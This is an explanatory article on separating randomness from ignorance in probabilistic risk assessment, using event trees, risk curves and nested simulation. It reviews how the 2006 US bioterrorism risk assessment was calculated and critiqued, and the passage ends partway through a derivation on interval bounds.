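# Separating randomness from ignorance in risk assessments of deliberate catastrophe

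## Two kinds of uncertainty in a catastrophe risk model

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how likely a disaster is, and how bad it would be, when too few such disasters have happened to base the estimate on past cases alone. Analysts split the disaster into steps, give each step a probability, attach a harm to each way the sequence can end, and combine the results. US nuclear engineers first used the method on a large scale in the 1970s, and the Department of Homeland Security applied it to bioterrorism in 2006. The probabilities in such a model are themselves uncertain, and experts disagree about how to handle that uncertainty.

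Two invented attackers show the difficulty. In case A, everyone knows that an attempt of this kind succeeds 10% of the time. In case B, the chance of success is either 0.1% or 19.9%, with both values equally likely, and nobody knows which is right. For a single attempt, the probability of success in case B is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 19.9% = 10%, the same as in case A, so a bettor should accept the same odds on either attacker. But in case A there is nothing left to learn about the chance itself, whereas in case B the true figure is certainly not 10%, and someone who better understood the attacker's methods or the defences could say which of the two values it is.

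The uncertainty in case A is aleatory, which means it is randomness in outcomes that would remain even if analysts knew every parameter of the model. A parameter is a fixed number that the model takes as an input, such as the success chance here. Case B has this randomness too, since the attempt may succeed or fail whichever value of that chance is correct. It also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the model's parameters. Evidence could reduce this second kind.

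Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses an example from Hofer to illustrate the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Someone throws one die repeatedly, while another lies under a cover and nobody has seen which face is up. One-sixth is a sensible probability for each face of both dice. But the covered die already shows a definite number, so lifting the cover would remove the uncertainty about it, whereas examining the table would not settle the next throw of the other die. Abrahamsson lists variability, randomness and irreducible uncertainty as other names for aleatory uncertainty, and ambiguity, ignorance and reducible uncertainty as other names for epistemic uncertainty.

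Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the model. The National Academies' *Lexicon*, a glossary attached to a National Research Council committee's 2008 review of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, classes the toss of a die as aleatory, even though enough information about the toss would in principle predict the result. A model that included the physics of the throw would turn some of that randomness into ignorance about speeds and angles. The Department of Homeland Security's glossary draws a similar distinction, with variation in the weather as its example of aleatory uncertainty and a limited state of knowledge as the source of epistemic uncertainty.

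Analysts usually express their ignorance about a parameter as a distribution over a probability, meaning a spread of possible values for an unknown probability. Case B puts half the weight on 0.1% and half on 19.9%; real assessments more often use a smooth curve. Averaging over the possible parameter values gives a single distribution of outcomes, the averaged distribution, which statisticians also call the mixture or the predictive distribution. For case B it is 10% success and 90% failure.

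A distribution cannot be recovered from its average. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two risk consultants whose paper *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* set much of the field's vocabulary, explained this with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, while the fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses is described by a probability curve over the possible fractions. The single number is the curve's mean, so it can be calculated from the curve, but the curve cannot be calculated from it. In the same way, the spread in case B averages to 10%, but so do any number of other spreads, including the one in case A, which puts all its weight on one value. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge, so in their terms case B has a probability distribution over a frequency.

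### An event tree with three steps

Analysts can rarely look up an attack's chance of success, so they calculate it from the probabilities of smaller steps using an event tree. An event tree is a diagram of successive steps that ends in consequences. Each step has several possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome is called a branch probability.

In an invented example, an attacker first has to prepare, which succeeds with probability 0.5. A prepared attacker then escapes detection with probability 0.4. An undetected attack fails with probability 0.5, causes limited harm (1,000 casualties) with probability 0.3 and causes severe harm (10,000 casualties) with probability 0.2. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the 0.4 applies to attackers who have finished preparing and may be quite wrong for attackers in general.

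Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Multiplying the result by the harm at the path's end gives the path's contribution to the expected harm.

| Path | Probability | Casualties | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation fails | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepared, then detected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepared, undetected, attack fails | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
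| Prepared, undetected, limited harm | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Prepared, undetected, severe harm | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 10,000 | 400 |

The five probabilities add up to 1. The attack does some harm with probability 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%, as in case A, and the expected harm is 60 + 400 = 460 casualties. No attack in this tree causes 460 casualties. The committee made the same point about expected values in general, using the example of a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 100 and so has an expected value of 50, which it can never take. The severe path has 4% of the probability and accounts for 87% of the expected harm.

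Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for a related reason. That definition can equate a rare, terrible event with a common, mild one. *Risk Curve*, a page in a TU Delft engineering textbook, gives an example in which one accident has a one in a hundred chance per year of killing 10 people and another has a one in a thousand chance per year of killing 100. Each adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, but few people would regard them as the same problem.

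A risk curve keeps the information that the expected value discards. For one fixed set of parameters, the curve, which the committee also called an exceedance-probability curve, gives the probability that harm exceeds each level. For the tree above, that probability is 10% for every level below 1,000 casualties, 4% from 1,000 to just below 10,000, and zero from 10,000 up.

To represent the ignorance of case B in the tree, suppose that the uncertain step is detection, and that a prepared attacker escapes it with probability either 0.4% or 79.6%, each equally likely. The average is 40%, the figure in the original tree. Every other branch stays the same.

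| Chance of escaping detection | Harm above 500 casualties | Harm above 5,000 casualties | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, known (case A) | 10% | 4% | 460 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 4.6 |
| 79.6% | 19.9% | 7.96% | 915.4 |
| 0.4% or 79.6%, averaged (case B) | 10% | 4% | 460 |

The top and bottom rows are identical. The middle rows, which differ by a factor of 199, form a small family of risk curves, a set with one curve for each possible set of parameters, shown together. Here there are only two. A chart showing only the averaged curve would look the same for both attackers.

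Real models have many uncertain branches, each with a continuous spread of possible values, so analysts generate the family of risk curves by computer. In a nested simulation, an outer loop draws one set of parameters, and an inner loop runs many random attacks through the tree with those parameters held fixed. Each pass of the outer loop yields one risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick proposed labelling the curves by confidence. The height of the 90% curve at a given level of damage is a frequency, and one can be 90% confident that damage at least that severe occurs no more often than that frequency.

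In the invented tree, the unknown affects one step of one attack. A shared unknown is an unknown parameter that affects several steps, attempts or years at once. It makes cases A and B give different results once the attacker can try more than once.

A spread over a parameter cannot express every doubt about a model. Abrahamsson, following an older classification by Parry, separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about whether the model has the right form and whether it is complete. If attackers can take a fourth step that the analyst never thought of, every curve in the family can be wrong. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a catch-all scenario for everything not on the list of scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing of the sort has happened yet, though this estimate rests on very little evidence.

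### From reactors to attackers

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, F. R. Farmer introduced the idea in the early 1960s of judging reactor safety by the reliability of the equipment that limits an accident, and the commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first major application of the method. The study, directed by MIT nuclear engineering professor Norman Rasmussen, took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. About 50 commercial plants of the relevant type were running in the United States, and none had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years. At the usual 95% level, that record rules out only melting rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk instead of measuring it.

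The estimate was possible because a reactor is made of parts that fail often enough to count. Pumps and valves of similar design run in many plants, so engineers can collect their failure rates. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists a growing body of operating data, faster computers and fault trees among the foundations of Rasmussen's approach. Fault trees are diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its components. Event trees then arranged the failures of whole safety systems into accident sequences.

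The data were still thin, and the team's presentation hid this. Notes under the charts in the executive summary gave the uncertainty as roughly a factor of five either way for the probabilities and four for the consequences. In a short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the summary presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the calculations supported. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the main criticism in a 1978 review led by H. W. Lewis concerned the uncertainty of the risk curves. In 1981 they published a family of curves that gave analysts a way to show that uncertainty.

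Even for industrial plants, epistemic uncertainty can be large. Abrahamsson describes a European exercise, completed in 2001, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often an accident would kill 100 people or more ranged over two orders of magnitude. Since the facility was the same, most of that range must have come from differences in the teams' data, models and assumptions.

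Much of what the reactor engineers could rely on is unavailable for deliberate attacks, because catastrophic attacks are rare and differ too much from one another to form a sample. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix to the committee's review, contrasts failures of valves and electronics, which repeat, with terrorist events, which do not. He argued that probabilities for events that do not repeat have to come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. These probabilities are personal judgements that vary between specialists, and the same specialist may give a different figure a year later. The committee wrote, in the chapter *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, that exceedance curves are much easier to construct for natural disasters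 and chemical accidents than for bioterrorism.

An attacker also makes decisions. Rasmussen's team borrowed its event trees from business decision analysis, where they were called "decision trees". The appendix *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) explains that the team changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident sequence involves few decisions. An attack involves many, and they can depend on the defenses. An attacker who learns that one route is well guarded may take another, whereas strengthening a pump does not make the valve next to it more likely to fail. Singpurwalla observed that ordinary event trees treat the opponent as nature, which does not intend harm.

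This makes the two uncertainties harder to separate. Kaplan and Garrick defined frequency through a thought experiment in which the same course of action is repeated many times. It is unclear what the repetitions would be when one particular group will choose one target once. The committee's lexicon gives the probability that a terrorist will use a particular agent as an example of *epistemic* probability, yet an event tree with a probability on that choice handles it with the same arithmetic as a throw of a die. The Department of Homeland Security nonetheless applied the reactor method to bioterrorism in 2006, using an event tree for deliberate releases with elicited probabilities on its branches. Three positions emerged in the resulting dispute.

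Kaplan and Garrick argue that analysts should report randomness and ignorance separately, as a family of risk curves. The committee held that only the averaged probabilities matter for choosing between policies, and that a separate layer for ignorance is therefore unnecessary. Singpurwalla and others hold that a model should represent an attacker's choices as decisions, not as random events.

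## How the 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment was calculated and what its charts showed

In 2004 the White House issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, which required regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to help the government decide how to spend its biodefense money. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first assessment in 2006, and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, ran the calculations. The main product was a ranking of 28 agents, meaning pathogens or toxins that an attacker might release, because other agencies had told DHS that they expected groups of agents in order of risk. According to the National Research Council's *Summary* of its 2008 review, DHS intended the ranking to reveal gaps in US defenses and support recommendations on investment.

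The committee first met DHS in August 2006 and issued a mildly worded interim report that November. In passages that DHS (2008) quoted in a later reply, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" and found the implementation mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as nuclear safety. It asked DHS to state the assessment's purpose more clearly, improve its analysis of attackers who adapt, and put more weight on managing risk.

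In its final report of 2008, the committee advised against using the assessment, or the version planned for 2008, for decisions until DHS had corrected the deficiencies. It explained that since its interim report it had received the full 2006 report and found errors in mathematics, modeling and presentation. DHS saw a draft in January 2008 and rejected the explanation. It had records of sending the full report on 16 October 2006 to the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, to another member, Gerald Brown, and to the academies' headquarters. DHS said this was at least three months before the interim report came out, which assumes publication in early 2007. If the committee's date of November 2006 is right, the gap would be a few weeks.

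DHS also argued that the committee had known about most of its objections when it wrote the interim report. DHS added that the committee had criticized a disease-spread model under consideration for 2008, not the one used in the 2006 assessment.

### From expert judgements to 500 event trees

The 2006 report contained no complete mathematical model, so the National Research Council's committee pieced the calculation together from documents and discussions with DHS analysts. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes the calculation.

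The event tree had 17 stages. The first was the rate at which each of four types of group begins an attack. Later stages included the choice of a type of target and an agent, preparation, interdiction (the authorities stopping the attack) and detection. The committee classified 12 of the 17 stages as decisions by the attacker. It objected to the tree assigning probabilities to those decisions, as it did to everything else. Multiplying the number of outcomes at each stage gives a maximum of about one billion paths through the tree.

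DHS made the problem smaller by analysing each agent separately. It set the probability of choosing the agent under study to 1 and applied the real selection probabilities at the end. That leaves about 36 million possible paths per agent. This agrees with the "more than 35 million" scenarios for a single agent on slides that DHS showed the committee in August 2006 and later attached to its published reply (DHS 2008). Many paths stop early because preparation fails or the authorities intervene. For the agent on the slides, 870,000 paths could end in harm.

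Specialists supplied the branch probabilities. For each outcome, they agreed on an expected probability and a range around it, for example 40% with a range from 20% to 60%. DHS treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles and fitted a beta distribution, a type of curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The model contained more than 3,000 such distributions.

The computer then drew 500 sets of branch probabilities by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into 500 slices of equal probability and takes one value from each. This covers the range more evenly than ordinary random sampling would. Each set produced an event tree with a single probability on each branch, and the computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, as in the three-step tree of the previous section.

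DHS estimated deaths with separate models. For each scenario, it multiplied several uncertain quantities, simulated 1,000 values of the product and sorted them into ten bins with boundaries at powers of ten. Only 11 of the 17 stages affected the consequences, but that still required nearly 140,000 different distributions for a single agent. The 2006 results left out uncertainty about the consequence models, an omission DHS attributed to "overwhelming processing requirements".

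For each of the 500 trees, the computer combined the distributions of deaths, weighting each by the probability of the path leading to it. This gave each tree one overall distribution of deaths, and so one risk curve and one expected number of deaths. The method is a nested simulation, except that the inner loop is replaced by exact multiplication along the branches instead of simulating random attacks. The distribution within each tree represented randomness, and the differences between trees represented the experts' ignorance.

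DHS then summarized the results for each agent with a mean, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile. The resulting chart had 28 vertical lines on a logarithmic scale, one for each agent, with a dot at the mean and a tick at each percentile. The real results are secret, so the version the committee published contains invented data.

### What the bars measured

The National Research Council committee's review contains conflicting accounts of these bars. In its step-by-step description, the committee wrote that the computer found the 5th and 95th percentiles of the consequences for each of the 500 trees, and that this sampling represented aleatory uncertainty. This implies that a bar shows how much the number of deaths might vary by chance. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee described the ticks as percentiles of *expected* fatalities, which are averages over that chance variation.

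Alan Washburn, an emeritus professor of operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School, reviewed the model at the committee's invitation. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an appendix to the committee's report, Washburn (2008) wrote the plotted quantity as E(Yₐ | θ), where Yₐ is the number of deaths from agent *a*, θ is a full set of branch probabilities, and E is the average over every random outcome those probabilities allow. The 500 trees have different values of θ and therefore different averages, and the ticks mark the spread of those averages. If the experts knew every branch probability exactly, the ticks would coincide with the dot, even if the attack itself remained unpredictable.

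DHS's documents confirm Washburn's reading. In a May 2007 note to the committee, DHS adopted his notation and wrote that it had estimated the distribution of E(Yₐ | θ) and reported its 5th and 95th percentiles. It called this quantity "consequence-averaged risk". The August 2006 slides are less explicit but consistent with this reading, since they list an emphasis on expected values among the main design choices. At least one committee member, Stephen Pollock, seems to have understood the outputs differently. In a September 2006 email, he described them as the deaths due to each agent on each simulation run, whereas each run produced an average.

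Two invented agents show how much this matters. Suppose that an attack with either agent has a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of getting through, that the experts consider the three values equally likely, and that this is their only source of ignorance. Agent P is not contagious and kills 1,000 people whenever an attack gets through. Agent Q is contagious. When an attack with Agent Q gets through, there is an 80% chance that the agent dies out without killing anyone and a 20% chance that it causes an outbreak that kills 5,000.

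| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if the chance of getting through is 40%, 50% or 60% | 400, 500 or 600 | 400, 500 or 600 |
| Bar on a DHS-style chart | 400 to 600 | 400 to 600 |
| 5th to 95th percentile of actual deaths | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 5,000 |
| Standard deviation of actual deaths | 500 | 1,500 |

The chart would show the same dot and the same bar for both agents. Neither agent can kill between 400 and 600 people in an attack, so the bar covers no possible outcome. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of a part due to ignorance and a part due to randomness. Ignorance accounts for about 2.7% of the variance for agent P and 0.3% for agent Q. This pattern is why Washburn remarked that the bars were too small, especially for infectious agents, whose damage varies most.

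Showing percentiles of actual deaths would not always fix the chart. Suppose that agent Q's outbreak is rarer and deadlier, killing 100,000 people in one of every hundred attacks that get through. The expected deaths stay the same, but the overall probability of an outbreak falls to 0.5%. The 95th percentile of actual deaths is then zero, so a bar based on percentiles would disappear for the agent that can do the most damage. A risk curve would still show the 0.5% chance of a death toll close to 100,000. Washburn asked for a display that included randomness but did not specify its form, which matters for rare catastrophes.

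Whether the bars were a mistake depends on their purpose. Washburn guessed that they were meant to help an official who wanted to spend money on an agent with a lower mean but a greater chance of disaster, and they omitted the information that official most needed. DHS said instead that the bars were instrumental in deciding which agents had clearly different risks, so that it could sort them into tiers as senior officials had asked. A spread of expected deaths is a reasonable basis for that judgement, because it shows how far the experts' ignorance could move an agent's position. But a reader who mistook the top tick for a bad case would have been badly misled, and the committee's own description shows how easy that mistake was to make.

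The ranking charts left out the randomness, but other parts of the assessment may have included it. The committee wrote that no analysis in the 2006 work made meaningful use of the family of risk curves. DHS answered that the first figure in the results chapter showed such a family, and that 83 pages of analyses of individual agents relied on the curves. The August 2006 slides show that the method produced these curves. The report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much its conclusions depended on them.

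### Dividing by total risk

For each agent, DHS multiplied the expected deaths from an attack by the probability that the attacker would choose that agent. It added up the results for all 28 agents and divided every mean and percentile by the total, so that the means summed to 1. The charts therefore showed relative risks instead of numbers of deaths. The committee complained that DHS never published the total used in this normalization, which made it impossible to convert the charts back into expected deaths or check them against independent estimates.

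To show what normalization concealed, the National Research Council committee imagined that the United States developed a cheap detector and taught people to shelter when the alarm sounded, cutting the expected consequences of every agent to a third. None of the normalized results would change, because the expected consequences of every agent would fall by the same proportion.

| Agent | Expected deaths at first | Share | All risks cut to a third | Share | Only X cut to a third | Share |
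|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 60% | 300 | 60% | 300 | 33% |
| Y | 450 | 30% | 150 | 30% | 450 | 50% |
| Z | 150 | 10% | 50 | 10% | 150 | 17% |

The last two columns also show that a program effective only against X makes Y and Z rise on the chart, although neither has become more dangerous. Someone comparing charts from different years could mistake a success against one agent for a growing threat from the others.

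DHS replied that it had explained the procedure in the 2006 report and at the committee's first meeting, and that its customers wanted relative risk. James Petro, who represented the White House Homeland Security Council, had told the committee in August 2006 that he was satisfied with the product and found relative priorities useful. DHS also cited a February 2007 presentation by Under Secretary Jay Cohen as clear evidence that officials wanted relative and not absolute risk. The relevant slide supports only part of that claim. It lists the assessment's customers and what each used it for, and two of the entries mention relative risk. The others concern needs such as medical countermeasures and food security. Nothing on the slide rules out absolute figures, though Cohen may have said more when he presented it.

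DHS had a better argument in its emails with Pollock. He had objected in August 2006 that dividing by the average total did not give a true relative risk. For example, an agent's 95th percentile could exceed 1, as though a single agent could account for more than all of the risk. Nancy McMillan, a Battelle statistician, proposed calculating each agent's share of the total within each of the 500 trees and basing the bars on those shares, which can never exceed 1. Pollock agreed that he would do it that way. DHS adopted the change for 2008 and was then surprised to read that the committee opposed normalization altogether. But Pollock had written that whether looking at relative contributions was advisable at all was "another issue", so his help with the method was not approval of the practice.

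DHS called removing normalization a "push of a button" change, and in computing terms it probably was. Dividing by a constant also doesn't change the order of the agents, so normalization preserved the ranking that the customers requested. But the presidential directive was about priorities for investment, and an official cannot tell from a ranking whether the top agent is worth ten million dollars of defense or ten billion. In the *Summary*, the National Research Council committee accepted that precise absolute levels might be neither predictable nor necessary, and asked only for some sense of magnitude.

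### How the computer drew the branch probabilities

The committee and DHS also disagreed about the numbers that went into the 500 trees. The probabilities at any one step must add up to 1, so they cannot vary independently. Washburn illustrated the difficulty with a step that has two outcomes. Suppose the experts describe their uncertainty about one outcome's probability with a flat curve and about the other's with a curve that peaks in the middle, both averaging 50%. These descriptions contradict each other, because one probability must fall by as much as the other rises, which makes the two curves mirror images. He thought DHS had dealt with two-outcome steps by asking about only one outcome, but that the problem remained at steps with three or more.

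According to the National Research Council committee, the computer took the outcomes of a step in order, drew each probability from that outcome's own beta distribution while allowing for the values already drawn, and gave the last outcome the remaining probability. The procedure therefore never used the experts' distribution for the last outcome, and the resulting probabilities followed a joint distribution that DHS had not described.

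DHS denied that it had sampled a separate distribution for each outcome. It had broken each step into a series of two-way splits. For example, a step might have outcomes A, B and C with average probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first split is between A and the other two, and A's share averages 50%. The second is between B and C, and B's share averages 60%, because B has 30 of the remaining 50 points. If the computer draws 0.6 for the first split and 0.5 for the second, A gets 0.6, and B and C each get half of the remaining 0.4, or 0.2. The three probabilities add up to 1 on every draw and average 50%, 30% and 20% over many draws.

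The August 2006 slides support DHS's position on the use of splits, but they show why the committee might have thought otherwise. DHS had first asked experts for the probability of B given that A had not happened. The experts found such questions hard, so they instead assigned probabilities to all the outcomes at once, and DHS converted their answers into splits.

The published chapter resolves much of this dispute, because in it the committee acknowledged that the drawn probabilities summed to 1. DHS's splits guarantee that sum, but they cannot match a separate range for every outcome, because the spreads of the two splits determine the spread of C. DHS therefore did not answer Washburn's objection about the last outcome. The flaw had a limited effect on the charts, since Washburn also found that the procedure gave the right averages. The committee proved that the averages alone determine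 the overall distribution of deaths, so wrong spreads could have moved the ticks on the charts but not the true position of the dots.

The argument over Latin hypercube sampling also concerned the ticks. Washburn suspected that the technique, which is designed to steady the estimate of the mean, might distort the percentiles. DHS answered that the technique gives an unbiased estimate of the whole distribution, from which it had read the percentiles. This is a good answer, although percentiles taken from an unbiased estimate of a distribution can still be biased. With 500 draws, the bias should be small. DHS conceded that it had not verified that 500 draws were enough to make the technique more efficient than ordinary sampling in a model with thousands of uncertain inputs.

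A less prominent step, estimating the probabilities for the choice of agent, could also have moved the dots. The tree had 32 places where an agent was chosen, with 28 branches each, which made 896 probabilities. Instead of asking experts about every one, DHS had intelligence specialists roughly rank the agents and combined this ranking with a score for each agent's characteristics. It raised the ranking to the power 0.6 and the score to the power 0.4, then multiplied them. Washburn pointed out that the question to the experts, about terrorists' "known preferences", could be interpreted in several ways. He also asked how an expert who already knew the agents' characteristics should answer, since the formula would adjust for them afterwards and they would in effect be counted twice.

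These selection probabilities were used directly to calculate the means on the chart. The committee reported that three of the 28 agents together had an 80% chance of selection. It recommended printing each agent's selection probability beside its bar so that readers could see whether a high position came from the harm the agent could do or from the experts' belief that an attacker would choose it.

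### The 2008 assessment

DHS kept the event-tree method for its next assessment, citing budget, schedule and the requirements of the presidential directives. In 2007 the White House had issued another directive, number 18, calling for an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by June 2008, with updates at least every two years. The committee advised against extending the 2006 approach to chemical and radioactive threats.

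DHS did plan to replace the two-way splits with Dirichlet distributions, which describe a set of probabilities that always add up to 1. Experts would set the average for each outcome and a single parameter for how certain they were about the whole set, so they could no longer supply the contradictory ranges that Washburn had criticized. DHS also planned to include uncertainty about the consequence models in the bars. The bars would then reflect the experts' ignorance more fully, but they would not show the randomness that Washburn wanted to see.

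The 2008 assessment used the new relative-risk charts, so readers still could not see expected numbers of deaths. It also added indirect economic, environmental and agricultural losses. DHS kept the distributions over branch probabilities, against the committee's advice, because it believed officials would otherwise accept a simple 1-to-N ranking as sound. It put off a wider examination of other modeling approaches until fiscal year 2009.

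## The view that randomness and ignorance should be reported separately

The bars on the 2006 charts showed the experts' ignorance but not the randomness. A single averaged curve would have combined the two, and readers could not have separated them. Many risk analysts object to both kinds of chart and want assessments to present the two uncertainties side by side.

US environmental regulators received this advice decades ago. A National Research Council committee noted in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) that William Ruckelshaus, who once headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had called in 1984 for distributions of estimates instead of "magic numbers". The committee complained that the agency had made little progress since. The agency later told its assessors to distinguish variability from uncertainty, which correspond roughly to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.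 EPA (2025) repeats the advice in a handbook chapter.

### Why one curve is not enough

Kaplan and Garrick noticed that whenever analysts present a risk curve, someone asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was a fair question and looked for a way for analysts to answer it. The difficulty was that they defined probability as a measure of confidence, so the question seems to ask how confident the analysts are in their own confidence.

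Kaplan and Garrick treated the risk curve as the still unknown record of many repetitions of the same course of action. Analysts can then assign probabilities to the candidate curves, and their confidence in any one curve is the probability they give to curves close to it. At every level of damage, the mean of the candidate frequencies equals the probability that analysts would have reported with a single curve. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that analysts lose nothing by replacing one curve with a family of curves.

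A single averaged curve is not enough to answer the audience's question, because very different states of knowledge can produce the same curve, as cases A and B did in the three-step attack tree.

Supporters of separation also argue that further study can reduce ignorance but not randomness, a difference that Abrahamsson considers the most important in practice. Suppose the defenders in that tree run one exercise, in which a team posing as a prepared attacker tries to escape detection. If everyone already knows that such attackers escape 40% of the time, the defenders learn nothing from the exercise, and the estimated chance of a harmful attack stays at 10%. If the chance of escaping is either 0.4% or 79.6%, with equal probability, they learn a great deal. When the team escapes, the probability of the low value falls from 50% to 0.5%, and the estimated chance of a harmful attack rises to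 19.8%. When the defenders catch the team, the probability of the high value falls to 17%, and the estimate drops to 3.5%. An official who saw only the 10% could not tell whether the exercise was worth running.

People who cannot tell ignorance from chance also misjudge how firm an estimate is. Suppose a government tolerates a 12% chance of a harmful attack. Both attackers are within the limit at an estimated 10%, although there is an even chance that the true figure for one of them is 19.9%. Abrahamsson wrote that comparing a calculated risk with a tolerability limit is fairly arbitrary without a description of the uncertainties. The opposite mistake is to treat a wide range of outcomes as a sign of poor knowledge. Next year's fire loss on one insured house will probably be zero but could be the full price of the house, yet insurers know the rate of house fires well.

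Kaplan and Garrick thought that families of curves would also remove the need for "relative risk", which they called an awkward notion. Engineers had started comparing designs in relative terms because they had little confidence in the calculated risk of any single design. If the results include the uncertainty, a reader can directly compare the families of curves for two designs.

Even supporters of separation don't think it is always necessary. Hoffman and Hammonds (1994), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, argued that analysts must first define what they are estimating. If the target is a fixed but unknown value, such as one person's exposure to a pollutant, one round of sampling is enough, and the spread of the results represents confidence about that value. If the target is an unknown distribution, such as the spread of exposures across a population, analysts need to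 sample in two dimensions, which produces many alternative distributions. The 2006 bars had a fixed but unknown target, the expected number of deaths from each agent.

A full analysis of both layers can be complex and expensive, which is another reason for restraint. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels of sophistication in the treatment of uncertainty and considered when a full analysis is justified. She also wrote that analysts of epistemic uncertainty cannot avoid the difficult problem of encoding evidence and expert judgement as probability distributions. A full analysis adds little for its expense if those distributions are poor.

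### Running a nested simulation

Analysts usually separate randomness from ignorance with a nested simulation, also called a two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo simulation. Each pass of the outer loop fixes the unknown parameters, then simulates many attacks to produce one risk curve. Analysts who also need a single curve average all the curves at each level of harm.

A small invented example uses the same attack tree. Preparation succeeds with probability 0.5, and an undetected attack causes limited harm (1,000 casualties) with probability 0.3. The experts are unsure of the probability that an attack escapes detection and the probability that an undetected attack causes severe harm (10,000 casualties). The outer loop draws five pairs of values for these two probabilities, and the inner loop simulates 1,000 attacks with each pair.

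| Set | Chance of escaping detection | Chance of severe harm if undetected | Attacks with over 500 casualties | Attacks with over 5,000 casualties | Mean casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 159 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 156 |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 491 |
| 4 | 55% | 25% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 788 |
| 5 | 70% | 15% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 610 |
| Averaged | | | 9.9% | 3.8% | 441 |

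Each numbered row is one risk curve, reduced to two points, and the five rows together make up the family of curves. The last row is the averaged curve, which is also the result of pooling all 5,000 simulated attacks and ignoring which set each came from.

Hoffman and Hammonds described two ways of reading such a family. A reader can fix the level of harm and see how its probability varies. Here, the chance of more than 500 casualties lies between 3.3% and 16.0%. Or the reader can fix the probability and see how the harm varies. The number of casualties that the worst 4% of attacks reach or exceed is zero with set 1, 1,000 with set 2 and 10,000 with the other three. They added that how much each input matters, relative to the others, depends on which part of the distribution the reader cares about. In this run, the chance of escaping detection largely determines whether there is any harm,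 but set 4 produces more severe attacks than set 5 even though its attackers escape less often.

The curves for sets 4 and 5 therefore cross, and no set is the worst at every level of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's 90% confidence curve takes the 90th percentile separately at each level of harm, so when curves cross, it can join points from different sets of parameters. It summarizes the family of curves and may not be the true curve in any possible state of the world.

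With the values in set 3, the exact probabilities are 10% and 4%, but the run gave 10.4% and 4.3% because of noise from simulating only 1,000 attacks. With 1,000 attacks, the typical error on a figure near 10% is about one percentage point; with 50, it would be about four. An analyst who simulates too few attacks in the inner loop can mistake this noise for ignorance, because both widen the family. Greater accuracy takes more computing time, and 500 draws with 1,000 attacks each already require half a million simulated attacks. The 2006 assessment avoided this noise by multiplying probabilities exactly along the branches.

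Readers can misinterpret the results of even a careful run. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to illustrate how labelling the inputs as aleatory or epistemic and simulating them in two stages may lead people to misread the upper and lower bounds on the estimated probabilities. One remedy is to summarise the family of results as a single probability. Two of the five sets above give more than a 12% chance of harm, so on this small sample there is a 40% probability that the chance of harm exceeds 12%. The conference paper *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes a measure of this kind, an epistemic probability of an aleatory probability, with the wind-induced movement of a tall building as its example.

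### Bounds instead of distributions

Other analysts also want to keep randomness and ignorance apart but object to drawing the unknown parameters from distributions. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) argued in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* that nested simulation often requires unjustified assumptions, and that analysts should use probability theory only for variability. For ignorance they recommended interval analysis, in which the analyst states the lowest and highest possible value of each input and calculates the lowest and highest possible result.

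A simple case shows what worried them. Suppose that an attack has to pass two steps, and that analysts know only that each chance of success lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Many would represent this ignorance with a uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and would assume that the two chances are independent. The attack succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the two chances. To find how likely the product is to be at most *z*, consider the first chance, *u*. If *u* is below *z*, the product is below *z* whatever the second chance is. If *u* is above *z*, the second chance must be at most *z/u*. Adding up all the cases gives

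P(product ≤ *z*) = *z* + ∫ (*z/u*) d*u* = *z* − *z* ln *z*,

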